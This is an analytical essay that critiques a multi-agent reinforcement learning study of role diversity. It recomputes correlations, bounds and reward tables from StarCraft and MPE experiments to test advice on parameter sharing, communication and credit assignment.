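The lanes case is the baseline with the agents' strength changed. One agent can lift a fruit worth 5, and the other can lift only a fruit worth 1. They still walk and lift side by side, at the same moments. The team loses 5 without the strong agent and 1 without the weak one.

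| Constructed case | Action-based distance | Observation overlap | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 6/9 | 1 and 1 |
| Chest | 3.5 | 6/9 | 1 and 1 |
| Corners | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Lanes | 0 | 6/9 | 5 and 1 |

Each case differs from the baseline in one column only. No formula could therefore derive any of the three measures from the other two.

The results depend on how we measure. Suppose we replace the missing agent in the chest case with a dummy that always holds the lever. If the dummy replaces the usual lever-holder, the team loses only one coin, because the other agent still collects on nine steps. If it replaces the usual collector, the team loses nine. The contributions become 0.1 and 0.9, and the case no longer separates action-based roles from contribution-based ones.

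Retraining would also change the lanes case. Given enough time, the strong agent could learn to collect both fruits, and the weak agent's contribution would fall to zero.

Cases like these are easy to build because the designer can hold everything else fixed, but during training everything can change. A strong agent will probably learn to go where the heavy fruit is, which changes its path and then its actions. The measures could therefore be independent in principle and still be correlated in most trained teams.

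### Illustrations from MPE and StarCraft

Hu and colleagues draw each kind of role in both their test environments. In the MPE drawings, grey circles are agents, black circles are goals, and dashed arrows of different colours are different actions. Larger agents earn more when they reach a goal. As with strength in the lanes case, two agents of different sizes could therefore make the same moves and earn different rewards.

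The StarCraft drawings follow three agents over five time steps. Counting their actions gives only two roles. Their fields of view also divide them, since agents 2 and 3 see some of the same ground and agent 1 shares none with either. For contributions, the drawing refers to the units' original attributes, such as how they attack and how well they withstand attacks. These attributes define contribution more loosely than the value gap, which is calculated from Q-values after training and need not follow from a unit's attributes.

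If one agent in a team of three is isolated, two of the three pairs have no overlap, so the average overlap cannot exceed one third. The three stalkers in 3s_vs_5z have an average overlap of 0.21. This would fit one isolated stalker and two others about 5 apart, but it would fit equally well if all three were about 12 apart. A lone decoy and three separate fighters can therefore produce the same average, even though they are rather different divisions of labour.

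For MPE, all three definitions appear together only in the drawings. Hu and colleagues report action-based diversity for five MPE tasks, ranging from 14.1 to 19.5, but do not report overlaps or value gaps, so any comparison across trained teams has to rely on StarCraft.

### Eight StarCraft battles

An appendix to the paper addresses whether the three definitions are redundant. Its table lists all the measures for eight battles, ordered from the smallest value gap to the largest. As before, a low overlap means that the agents' paths differ a lot.

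| Battle | Value gap | Overlap | Separate actions | Grouped actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 0.03 | 0.40 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 0.06 | 0.31 | 19.3 | 3.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.09 | 0.21 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| 4m_vs_5m | 0.13 | 0.47 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| 4m_vs_3z | 0.25 | 0.35 | 12.1 | 3.8 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_3z | 0.61 | 0.41 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 0.75 | 0.25 | 15.8 | 2.7 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 0.82 | 0.18 | 22.5 | 6.2 |

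Another of their tables gives slightly different overlaps for two battles, 0.37 for 4m_vs_3z and 0.32 for 4m_vs_4z. The eight battles rank in the same order by overlap whichever values are used.

The value gaps have a more serious problem. If the gap is a difference divided by the largest Q-value in the team, and no Q-value is negative, the average over the six pairs in a team of four cannot exceed 2/3, which it reaches when two agents have the top value and the other two have zero. Yet the table has 0.75 and 0.82. Either some Q-values were negative, which VDN allows, or Hu and colleagues divided by the larger value in each pair, or the figures are not pair averages. The value gap is therefore the least reliable column in the table, though the jump from 0.25 to 0.61 is large enough that the mixed team probably does differ from the others.

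In two battles where the learning side has a single unit type, the agents' paths differ even though their value gaps are small. The value gap is 0.09 and the path overlap is 0.21 in 3s_vs_5z, compared with 0.13 and 0.47 in 4m_vs_5m. If every pair in a team were equally far apart, the stalkers in 3s_vs_5z would be about 12 apart and the marines in 4m_vs_5m about 8.

The type of enemy may explain the difference. Zealots are especially effective against stalkers, as Samvelyan and colleagues note, so the stalkers have to kite them. Stalkers chased by different zealots will tend to drift apart. Marines fighting other marines have less reason to run and can all shoot from roughly the same place. Hu and colleagues plot overlap curves for one battle of each kind, and the curves diverge as the fighting goes on, which fits this explanation.

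For the mixed team in 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z, the diversity of grouped actions is 2.7, the same as in 3s_vs_5z. The diversity of separate actions is 15.8 and 18.7 respectively, and the overlaps are also close, at 0.25 and 0.21. But the value gaps are 0.75 and 0.09, a difference that the actions and overlaps give no reason to expect.

A similar contrast holds against three zealots. The mixed team and the four marines have similar overlaps (0.41 and 0.35) and similar values for separate actions (13.2 and 12.1), but the mixed team's value gap is more than twice as large. The order reverses for grouped actions, where the four identical marines differ more in how they divide their time between kinds of action (3.8) than the four different units do (2.4).

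These battles roughly correspond to the lanes case, and 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z roughly corresponds to the chest case. In that battle, the colossus, stalker and zealot have the highest diversity of grouped actions in the table and a fairly high overlap of 0.40, but the smallest value gap, 0.03.

The corners case is harder to match. The best candidate is 3s_vs_5z, where the agents are far apart and the value gap is small, but whether their actions are similar depends on whether actions are grouped or counted separately. Hu and colleagues describe action-based diversity as relatively small there. That is true when actions are grouped, as only two of the eight battles score lower, but 3s_vs_5z has the fourth-highest value when they are counted separately. *SMAUG* (2024), which presents a method for recognising subtasks during play, offers an argument for grouping. It notes that attacks on different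 targets have similar effects on the corridor map, where the enemies are all of one type. The same could apply to the five identical zealots in 3s_vs_5z, although it still matters whether the stalkers fire at the same one.

### How much the measures move together

Hu and colleagues conclude that contribution-based diversity cannot be inferred from action-based or trajectory-based diversity. They add that it depends more on differences in the agents' behaviour, which is puzzling because actions and trajectories are behaviour. They may have meant differences in unit type, which they designed the measure to detect, but 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z would be an exception. They also hold that the three definitions are linked in theory, and attribute the weak link in the experiments to more complicated settings.

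The paper gives no correlations, but they are easy to calculate from the table. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the battles in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Here, path diversity is one minus the overlap.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate actions and path diversity | 0.64 |
| Grouped actions and path diversity | 0.42 |
| Path diversity and value gap | 0.33 |
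| Separate actions and value gap | −0.10 |
| Grouped actions and value gap | −0.17 |

At face value, these numbers support Hu and colleagues, because actions and paths are somewhat correlated and the value gap is only weakly correlated with either. But with only eight battles, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.65.

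The highest correlation, 0.64 between separate actions and path diversity, also depends heavily on two battles. It drops to 0.14 without 4m_vs_5m and 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z, which lie at opposite ends of both scales. Removing extremes usually weakens a correlation, but the drop should be smaller if the relationship is solid across battles.

The near-zero correlation between the diversity of separate actions and the value gap may combine two opposite patterns. For the mixed team, every measure of diversity rises as the number of zealots goes from three to five. In the other five battles, the value gap tends to be smaller where separate actions are more diverse, with a rank correlation of −0.9. For example, when the marines face four zealots instead of three, their action diversity rises from 12.1 to 19.3 and their value gap falls from 0.25 to 0.06.

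Five battles are too few for the correlation of −0.9 to be reliable, especially since the two groups were chosen after looking at the figures. Still, it suggests that the relationship between two measures could depend on the kind of team. If so, a single correlation over all battles would be misleading.

The eight battles are not independent examples either. Three have the same team, two more differ only in whether four marines face three or four zealots, and six have only zealots as enemies. Even if the battles were independent, a test would need about 30 of them for a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for one of 0.3. SMAC has only 14 standard battles, so a proper test would require new ones.

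More battles would not fix errors in the measures. If the value gap partly reflects an arbitrary division of the team's value, its correlation with anything else will look weaker than it should. The low correlations may therefore be weak evidence about a unit's marginal contribution, which is what the team would lose without it. Nobody has compared marginal contributions with actions and paths in these battles, although removing one unit at a time from a simulated battle is not difficult.

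Eight battles are enough to provide counterexamples, as long as the measurements are sound. Two of the teams had the same diversity of grouped actions and similar overlaps, but their value gaps were 0.75 and 0.09. This difference casts doubt on any simple rule for predicting the value gap from diversity and overlap.

Even if a team's average differences in trajectory and in action were strongly correlated across battles, the two definitions might not pick out the same agents. Suppose agents A and B stand together while C is far away, and A holds a lever while B and C collect coins. The specialist is C under the trajectory-based definition but A under the action-based one. Two of the three pairs of agents differ under each definition, so the two averages could still rise and fall together across many games.

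Answering that question requires the distances between individual pairs of agents, but Hu and colleagues average these within each battle. Their eight battles contain 42 pairs. Comparing the three distances for each pair would test this more directly than comparing eight averages, although pairs from the same team are not independent. It would not require training new teams if the recordings and networks still exist.

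## Does theory tie the three definitions together?

Hu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the three measures are related. They prove two upper bounds on the error in a team's learned Q-value, one for agents with separate networks and one for agents that share a network. They interpret the first bound as containing the spread of the agents' contributions, and sharing a network as splitting this spread into an action-based part and a trajectory-based part.

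### Separate networks

The argument starts from each agent's optimal Q-function, $Q_i^*$, which gives the value of each action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Hu and colleagues approximate the team's optimal Q-value by a weighted average:

$$Q_{tot}^*\approx\sum_{i=1}^n w_iQ_i^*,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1$$

The weights divide the credit among the agents. VDN gives every agent a weight of $1/n$, since an average differs from a sum only in scale. If $\mathbf{w}^*$ stands for the best weights and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ for the weights the team actually uses, the first theorem is

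$$\text{Err}\le\sqrt{n}\,\|\mathbf{w}^*-\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|\,\left\|\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_n(\mathbf{Q}^*)}\right\|_{1,\mu}+E$$

Err is how much the team's error exceeds that of the best weighted average. $\mathrm{Var}_n$ is the variance of the agents' Q-values in one situation, and the norm around its square root averages over situations. $E$ covers the ordinary errors of learning a Q-function. The bound multiplies the square root of the number of agents, the error in the credit weights, and the spread of the agents' Q-values. Hu and colleagues associate this product with the contribution-based role.

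Suppose two agents have Q-values of 10 and 2, and the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The team's value is then 7.6. Estimated weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 6, an error of 1.6. The formula gives the same error: $\sqrt{2}$ times a weight error of 0.283 times a standard deviation of 4 is 1.6. If both agents had a Q-value of 6, either set of weights would give 6 and the error would be zero.

With more agents, the product can overstate the error. If three agents have Q-values of 5, 5 and 11, and the estimate moves 0.1 of weight between the two agents with equal Q-values, the team's value doesn't change, but the product is 0.69.

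The zero error for equal Q-values depends on the weights summing to one, which QMIX does not require. For example, if the weights should be 1 and 1 but training produces 0.8 and 1, two agents with Q-values of 6 each get a team value of 10.8 instead of 12.

The spread in the bound also differs from the value gap, which divides by the largest Q-value. Q-values of 10 and 2 differ by 8, as do 108 and 100, but the value gap is 0.8 for the first pair and only 0.07 for the second. The same mistake in the weights reduces the value by 1.6 in both cases.

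### The ordinary errors of learning

For $E$, Hu and colleagues borrow a single-agent result from *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019). It concerns fitted Q-iteration, which repeats a simple step: draw a batch of data, compute a target for each example from the reward and the current Q-function, and fit a new Q-function to those targets. The result has three parts:

$$E=\frac{4\phi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\omega}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_0}{N}}\right)+\frac{4\gamma^{T+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}M$$

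The part with $\omega$ is the approximation error, which measures how poorly the chosen type of network can fit its targets. The factor $\phi$ is larger when the training data poorly cover the situations that other policies would reach. The middle part is the statistical error, which falls with the number of samples $N$ and rises with $N_0$, a measure of the network's flexibility. The last part is the algorithmic error, which shrinks with the number of rounds $T$. $M$ is the largest possible reward.

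These parts of the bound can be much larger than the parts that depend on roles. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a Q-value can be off by at most 200. But a fitting error of 0.01 adds at least 396 to the bound, because $\phi$ is never below 1. The bound can therefore suggest which quantities matter, but in a case like this it can't show how much they matter.

### One shared network

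When all agents share a Q-function, let $\bar{Q}^*$ be the best shared one. The second theorem is

$$\text{Err}\le\left\|\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^*(Q_i^*-\bar{Q}^*)\right\|_{1,\mu}+\sqrt{n}\,\|\mathbf{w}^*-\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|\,\left\|\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_n(\bar{\mathbf{Q}}^*)}\right\|_{1,\mu}+E'$$

The new term is a bias that depends on how far each agent's best Q-function is from the shared one. It disappears if all agents have the same best Q-function, so Hu and colleagues link it to the action-based role. The spread is now between outputs of a single function, which can differ only if the agents' inputs differ. Hu and colleagues attribute it to different observations and link it to the trajectory-based role.

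Suppose the two agents from the earlier example are in identical situations and the shared network gives both a value of 6. The spread is zero, and the bias is $0.7\times4-0.3\times4$, again 1.6.

$E'$ is the same as $E$ except that the network learns from $nN$ samples instead of $N$. At first sight, four agents would halve the statistical error, but $N_0$ also grows with the amount of data. Hu and colleagues therefore derive a more careful rate under assumptions about how smooth the Q-functions are. Leaving out logarithms, the statistical error falls roughly as

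$$N^{-\beta/(2\beta+t)}$$

where $\beta$ measures smoothness and $t$ is the number of inputs that matter. With $\beta=1$ and $t=4$, pooling the data of four agents reduces the error by about 21%. The real gain may be smaller, because the theorem treats the pooled samples as independent, whereas teammates who stand together record much the same events.

Under the same formula, communication increases the amount of data needed. If messages raise $t$ from 4 to 8, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 64 times. But Hu and colleagues also expect communication to make the agents' inputs more alike and so reduce the spread.

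The trade-off between pooled data and bias also appears outside team tasks. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies agents that learn from their own data and combine their models. The main part of the variance falls in proportion to the number of agents, but differences between the agents add an error.

### Values are not actions or paths

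Both theorems contain Q-functions but no action frequency or observation overlap. Their link to the first two definitions of role is therefore an interpretation, and cases where it fails are easy to find.

Suppose one agent values attacking at 10 and retreating at 9, and another values them at 2 and 1. Both always attack, so their action-based role distance is zero. A shared network that learns the average values, 6 and 5, still has a bias of 1.6 with the weights above. Now suppose one agent values attacking at 6.1 and retreating at 6.0, and the other values them at 6.0 and 6.1. They never choose the same action, so their role distance is infinite, but a shared value of 6.05 for both actions gives a bias of at most 0.05.

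*Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the loss from parameter sharing directly in action probabilities, and proves that a shared policy can become exponentially worse as the team grows. Suppose, for example, that a team wins only if five particular agents go left and the other five go right at the same moment, and all ten see the same thing. The best shared policy picks each direction half the time and succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, while separate policies can succeed every time. This result links parameter sharing to actions much more closely than the bias in Hu and colleagues' theorem does.

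The trajectory-based link has similar gaps. The two guards at opposite gates see nothing in common but could have equal Q-values. A healthy marine and a nearly dead one standing side by side can see almost the same things and have very different Q-values.

Including an identity number in each agent's input causes a further problem. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can represent every agent's best policy if the observation shows which agent it belongs to. The same reasoning applies to Q-functions. In the example with Q-values of 10 and 2, a shared network with identity numbers can output both values. The bias falls from 1.6 to zero and the spread rises from zero to 4, but the error is still 1.6 if the estimated weights are equal. Under Hu and colleagues' labels, the whole difference would now be attributed to the agents'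 trajectories, although neither agent has moved.

A network that can represent the right answer may not learn it. The bias term leaves out the interference that Christianos and colleagues found in shared networks with identity numbers. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also attributes poor performance to this interference when agents differ in abilities and goals.

Finally, the bias and the new spread don't always add up to the old spread. If the two agents have equal true weights and no identity numbers, the bias is $0.5\times4-0.5\times4=0$ and the new spread is also zero, but their Q-values still differ by 8. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition "does not always hold".

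### Separate rewards

The proof also assumes that each agent learns independently from its own reward. Hu and colleagues call these assumptions "idealistic and limited", and their tasks give the whole team one shared reward. A separate reward gives each agent a definite $Q_i^*$, but VDN divides a shared reward in a partly arbitrary way, so the Q-values that Hu and colleagues measure need not match the ones in their theorems.

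Wang and colleagues start their theory of value factorisation from the shared reward instead, and they identify different dangers. They construct a task with two agents and two states in which VDN's Q-values grow without limit if the training data come from random actions and the discount factor is above 0.8. More data of the same kind would not prevent this. If the data come from the team's current policy with little exploration, there is at least one stable solution that gives the optimal policy.

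Wang and colleagues also study the broadest class of methods in which the agents' individual best actions always form the team's best joint action. QPLEX covers this whole class, while VDN covers only a small part of it. For the full class, they prove convergence to the optimal values whatever policy collected the data, as long as that policy tries every action. The proofs require each agent's observation to reveal the full state, which ordinary StarCraft observations do not. Still, the risk in this theory comes from a mixing rule that is too rigid for its data, and the theory includes no measure of role diversity.

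Another approach is to give up deriving one kind of difference from another. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses one formula for five kinds:

$$d_{ij}^F=\int D\big[F_i(\cdot|x),F_j(\cdot|x)\big]\,p(x)\,dx$$

$F$ can be an agent's policy, its observation function, its reward function, the way the environment changes the agent, or the way the agent changes the environment. $D$ compares the two agents' outputs for the same input $x$, and $p(x)$ weights each input by how common it is. The five distances have the same form, but one does not necessarily predict another. In a task with one shared reward, the distance between reward functions is zero, whereas Hu and colleagues' proof allows each agent to have a different reward function.

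### Bounds and advice

Even if the theorems applied fully to these tasks, Hu and colleagues' advice would not follow directly from them. The first bound multiplies the error in the credit weights by the spread of Q-values, so good weights matter more when contributions differ more. Hu and colleagues themselves write that credit assignment can then greatly reduce the error, yet they advise avoiding learned credit assignment when the value gap is above 0.5.

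In the example with Q-values of 10 and 2, VDN's equal weights cause an error of 1.6 that no amount of data removes. Learned weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would reduce the error to 0.4, but learned weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would raise it to 4. If the Q-values were 6.5 and 5.5, the three errors would be only 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. Learning the weights can therefore help or hurt more when the Q-values are further apart.

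Hu and colleagues reply that QMIX's mixing network fails to fit the team's Q-value when contributions differ widely, and so becomes an extra burden. They base this on QMIX's lower rewards in battles with a large value gap. The explanation is plausible, since a flexible network can be hard to train even if it could represent a better answer than VDN's. But the theorem can't support it, because the proof takes the estimated weights as given and doesn't cover how a network learns them. They also report rewards, not fitting errors, and low rewards could have other causes, such as poor exploration. Comparing how well QMIX and VDN fit their targets in the same battles would test the explanation directly. Hu's thesis repeats the advice and the explanation but omits the theorems.

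The advice on communication has a similar problem. If communication reduces the spread caused by different observations, it should help most when agents' paths differ widely, but Hu and colleagues recommend avoiding it in that case. The harm from the extra inputs could outweigh the benefit of the smaller spread, particularly when teammates' observations have little in common, but the bounds don't determine which effect is larger.

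## Do the measures predict which way of training works?

Since the error bounds do not settle how to train a team, the advice has to rest on experiments. Hu and colleagues offer three rules:

- Train a separate network for each agent when action-based role diversity is large.
- Do without communication when observation overlap is below 30 percent.
- Avoid learned credit assignment, such as QMIX's mixing network, when the value gap is above 0.5.

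Each rule also applies in reverse, so low action diversity is a reason to share one network. The rule on separate networks has no cut-off for action diversity.

Hu and colleagues measured each task's roles on their VDN baseline, which has separate networks and no communication. They then trained teams in other ways and compared the rewards halfway through training and at the end. Every result is an average over eight random seeds, but the tables don't show how much results varied between seeds, so small differences are hard to judge. If single runs of a StarCraft battle have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two eight-run averages has a standard error of 1 point.

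The design has two other weaknesses. The cut-offs come from the same tasks that illustrate them and are untested on new ones. The role measurements also come from one of the teams in the comparison between separate and shared networks. If separate networks train well on a task, their agents have more opportunity to specialise. That could raise both their measured diversity and their reward, even if diversity doesn't cause the higher reward.

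### Separate networks or a shared one

The table shows how much reward VDN teams gained between the point where the different ways of sharing began to give different results and the end of training. The first five tasks are from MPE and the rest are from StarCraft. Diversity is the version that counts every action separately. The conference paper leaves the diversity of DoubleSpread-4 blank, and the figure here comes from Hu's thesis.

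| Task | Action diversity | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSpread | 14.1 | 142.9 | 198.0 |
| DoubleSpread-2 | 17.6 | 53.2 | 15.9 |
| Tag | 17.8 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Adversary | 18.3 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| DoubleSpread-4 | 19.5 | 192.4 | 5.3 |
| 4m_vs_5m | 9.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 4m_vs_3z | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| 2m | 12.2 | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_3z | 13.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 15.8 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
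| 3s_vs_5z | 18.7 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 19.3 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 22.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 22.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 32.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

Of the five MPE tasks, the most and least diverse fit the rule well. On DoubleSpread-4, the most diverse, separate networks gained 192.4 and a shared network only 5.3. On SimpleSpread, the least diverse, the shared network gained 198.0 and separate networks 142.9.

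The StarCraft results also support the rule. Separate networks did better in the four most diverse battles, and a shared network did at least slightly better in the four least diverse. Over all ten battles, the rank correlation between diversity and the advantage of separate networks is 0.76, which would be significant at the 5% level if the battles were independent. The correlation falls to 0.54 when actions are grouped by kind, so the results favour counting every action separately.

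Action diversity also seems to be the best of the three measures for deciding whether to use separate networks. In the eight battles with all three measures, its rank correlation with the advantage of separate networks is 0.71, compared with 0.50 for path diversity and 0.13 for the value gap. Eight battles are too few to be sure of this order.

Using a cut-off of 15 would give the better option in 12 of the 15 tasks, whereas always sharing would be right in eight and never sharing in seven. The three errors (Tag, Adversary and 3s_vs_5z) would each reduce performance only slightly with VDN. However, this cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, so it would probably do worse on new tasks.

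Some of the StarCraft figures are also doubtful. The shared team in 2m started at 6.0 and gained 17.6, which makes 23.6, but SMAC normally limits the reward to about 20. Either the table contains an error or this non-standard battle uses a different scale. Leaving out 2m lowers the correlation only slightly, to 0.74.

The result for 3s_vs_4z is odd for a different reason. With separate networks, three stalkers earned about 9 points against four zealots and 16 against five, although four should be easier to beat. The team with the highest diversity in the table may therefore not have learned to fight well.

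### Similar diversity, opposite results

DoubleSpread-2 and Tag have almost the same diversity, 17.6 and 17.8, but a different way of training worked better on each. On DoubleSpread-2, separate networks gained more than three times as much as a shared one. On Tag, the shared network did slightly better, and the difference was larger with QMIX, which reached 36.0 with sharing and 22.5 without.

No cut-off can work for both tasks, because the task that needs separate networks has the slightly lower diversity. The same problem arises in StarCraft, where sharing helped in 3s_vs_5z but not in 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z, which has the lower diversity.

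The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with six other algorithms, including MAPPO, which adjusts each agent's action probabilities directly and uses a central estimate of the team's value during training. On DoubleSpread-4, MAPPO finished at 504.8 with a shared network, the highest score of any combination on that task, and at 261.1 with separate networks. The rule recommends separate networks here, so following it with MAPPO would have lost about half the reward.

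Halfway through training, the two MAPPO teams were much closer, at 291.7 and 261.4. The shared team then kept improving, while the team with separate networks stopped improving. The separate networks may have settled into a poor strategy, which is a different problem from a shared network being unable to represent different roles. The diversity figure can't distinguish these problems because it comes from a VDN team.

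In StarCraft, the direction of the difference was more consistent across algorithms, and all six finished with higher rewards using separate networks in both 4m_vs_4z and 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z. In 4m_vs_4z, however, five of the six earned less than 6 points with either way of training, so most of the agreement there comes from teams that fought badly.

Hu and colleagues also tested partial sharing, in which the agents share one recurrent layer, the part of the network that keeps track of past observations, but each agent has its own layer for processing its input. They report this option for VDN in ten tasks. Compared with separate networks and full sharing, it had the highest final reward in four of those tasks and never had the lowest. In 4m_vs_4z, for example, its reward was 14.7, compared with 12.7 for separate networks and 8.4 for full sharing.

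Partial sharing is therefore a sensible default when nobody has measured the roles. On DoubleSpread-4, however, it gained 91.3, less than half as much as separate networks did.

### Communication and how far agents see

Only six battles test communication directly. Hu and colleagues also ran a related test, varying how far the agents could see. In the table, the communication column shows the change in final reward, and the last three columns show the final reward at each sight radius.

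| Battle | Overlap | Communication | Radius 6 | Radius 9 | Radius 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4m_vs_5m | 0.47 | +0.5 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_3z | 0.41 | – | 19.5 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 0.40 | +0.2 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| 4m_vs_3z | 0.35 | +0.1 | – | – | – |
| 4m_vs_4z | 0.31 | +1.2 | – | – | – |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 0.25 | −0.8 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.21 | −0.9 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
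| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 0.18 | – | 17.7 | 15.3 | 10.4 |

Communication helped in all four battles with an overlap above 30 percent and hurt in the two with less. This fits the rule, but it is weak evidence. If overlap were unrelated to the effect of communication, the two losses would still fall in the two battles with the lowest overlap one time in 15. The changes are also so small that they could be mostly noise, and the largest gain was in a battle with an overlap close to the cut-off, not in the one with the highest overlap.

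The effects were larger halfway through training, ranging from +2.7 in 4m_vs_4z to −2.8 in 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z. Communication may therefore affect these teams' learning speed more than their final performance.

The test also covers only averaged observations, and averaging can destroy useful information. If a zealot is five units west of one marine and five units east of another, the average of the two relative positions is zero, and a third marine can't work out from that where either teammate saw the zealot. The experiment can't rule out that agents that send a few selected facts benefit most when they are far apart.

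Changing the sight radius had much larger effects. With the mixed team against five zealots, the final reward fell from 17.7 at radius 6 to 10.4 at radius 18. For the three stalkers in 3s_vs_5z, it fell by 5.4 points over the same range. At overlaps of 0.40 and above, increasing the radius made almost no difference.

Ranking the six battles in this test by overlap gives the same order as ranking them by the change in reward from radius 6 to radius 18. A random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. This is the strongest result in the study for any of the rules, although three of the six battles use the same team.

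In principle, seeing further cannot make the best possible team worse, because agents could ignore anything beyond the shorter radius. The loss must therefore come from learning. Hu and colleagues blame the burden of extra inputs early in training, which they expect to be greater when agents see different things. Against five zealots, agents with the longest radius fell further behind those with the shortest, from 5.3 points halfway through training to 7.3 at the end.

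However, overlap may not be the cause. The three battles where longer sight did serious harm are the only ones in this test with four or more zealots, and agents surrounded by many melee attackers may have more to learn from a crowded view. The battle 4m_vs_4z could help separate the two explanations, since it has four zealots but an overlap slightly above 30 percent, but Hu and colleagues did not vary the sight radius there.

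Inferring the effects of communication from those of sight is also a large step. A longer sight radius gives an agent exact positions relative to itself, while the communication test gives it a blurred average. The radius also changes the overlap. Two agents with an overlap of 0.18 at radius 9 would have an overlap of about 0.55 at radius 18 if they stood in the same places. The rule would then recommend communication for agents that are already struggling with too much information.

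### One team behind the rule on credit

The third rule has the most dramatic numbers. These are the final rewards for teams with separate networks:

| Battle | Value gap | VDN | QMIX | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 0.03 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 0.06 | 17.1 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.09 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 4m_vs_5m | 0.13 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
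| 4m_vs_3z | 0.25 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 11.1 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_3z | 0.61 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 0.75 | 19.8 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 0.82 | 15.3 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

QMIX did slightly better than VDN in the three battles with the smallest value gaps, matched it in the next two and did far worse in the three with the largest gaps. Against four zealots, VDN earned 19.8 and QMIX 6.1. A shared network gave the same pattern, so QMIX's failure does not depend on how the agents' own networks were set up.

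All three battles above 0.5 use the same four-unit team, which QMIX could not train. Any other property that sets this team apart from the others could therefore explain the results equally well. No battle falls between 0.25 and 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.6 would fit the data as well as 0.5 does.

Within that team, a larger gap did not clearly put QMIX further behind VDN. QMIX trailed by 11.8, 13.7 and 11.7 points as the gap rose from 0.61 to 0.82. QMIX's reward did fall steadily from 40% to 24% of VDN's, but the battles were also getting harder.

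QMIX's failure against three zealots is strange. Even independent Q-learning earned 19.2, so this battle needs little coordination. QMIX earned 7.8 and hardly improved during training, although its mixing network could in principle reproduce VDN's sum. An ordinary mismatch between method and task should lower the reward somewhat without preventing almost all learning.

The true state, which only QMIX uses, could be part of the explanation. If this custom battle uses an unusual format or scale for its state, only QMIX's performance would suffer. Training QMIX with a constant in place of the state would be a simple way to test this. Trying several learning rates would also help show whether the problem lies in the team or in the settings.

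Having different unit types is not enough to cause the failure. The colossus, stalker and zealot in 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z are all different, yet QMIX had its second-largest advantage there. This is a reason to use a measured value gap rather than a count of unit types, provided the gap measures something real. The suspect values for the four-unit team leave that in doubt.

Later methods that build on QMIX, such as CIA on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and ACORM on MMM2, have done well with mixed armies. Nobody has reported the value gap for those teams, so these results don't refute the cut-off. But they do show that a mixed army alone isn't a reason to avoid learned credit. They also suggest that when QMIX performs poorly, one option is to improve its mixing network instead of dropping it.

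Another result suggests that accurate credit helps. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) compares giving every agent the team's average reward with dividing the reward according to the damage each agent deals. The teams are drawn at random from three unit types in SMACv2, and all agents use one MAPPO network. When agents could not observe their own unit type, individual rewards raised the win rate from 24% to 39%. When they could, the rate rose from 39% to 48%, but the individual-reward runs varied so much that this difference could be chance. Each case had only three seeds, and the credit came from a fixed formula rather than a learned network.

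The rule also recommends independent learning as an alternative when the value gap is large. The results support this only against three zealots. Against four, independent Q-learning earned about half as much as VDN, and against five it earned less than half. A safer conclusion is that VDN specifically worked well for this team.

### Have later studies tested the rules?

No later published study seems to have replicated the three rules with their cut-offs or used those cut-offs to choose a training method. Hu's thesis repeats the advice in general terms, without the figures of 30 percent and 0.5, and does not test it further. If an early measurement favours separate networks, the thesis suggests giving each agent a copy of the shared network and training the copies separately, which keeps the earlier learning and so takes less training than starting again. It does not report how well this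 works.

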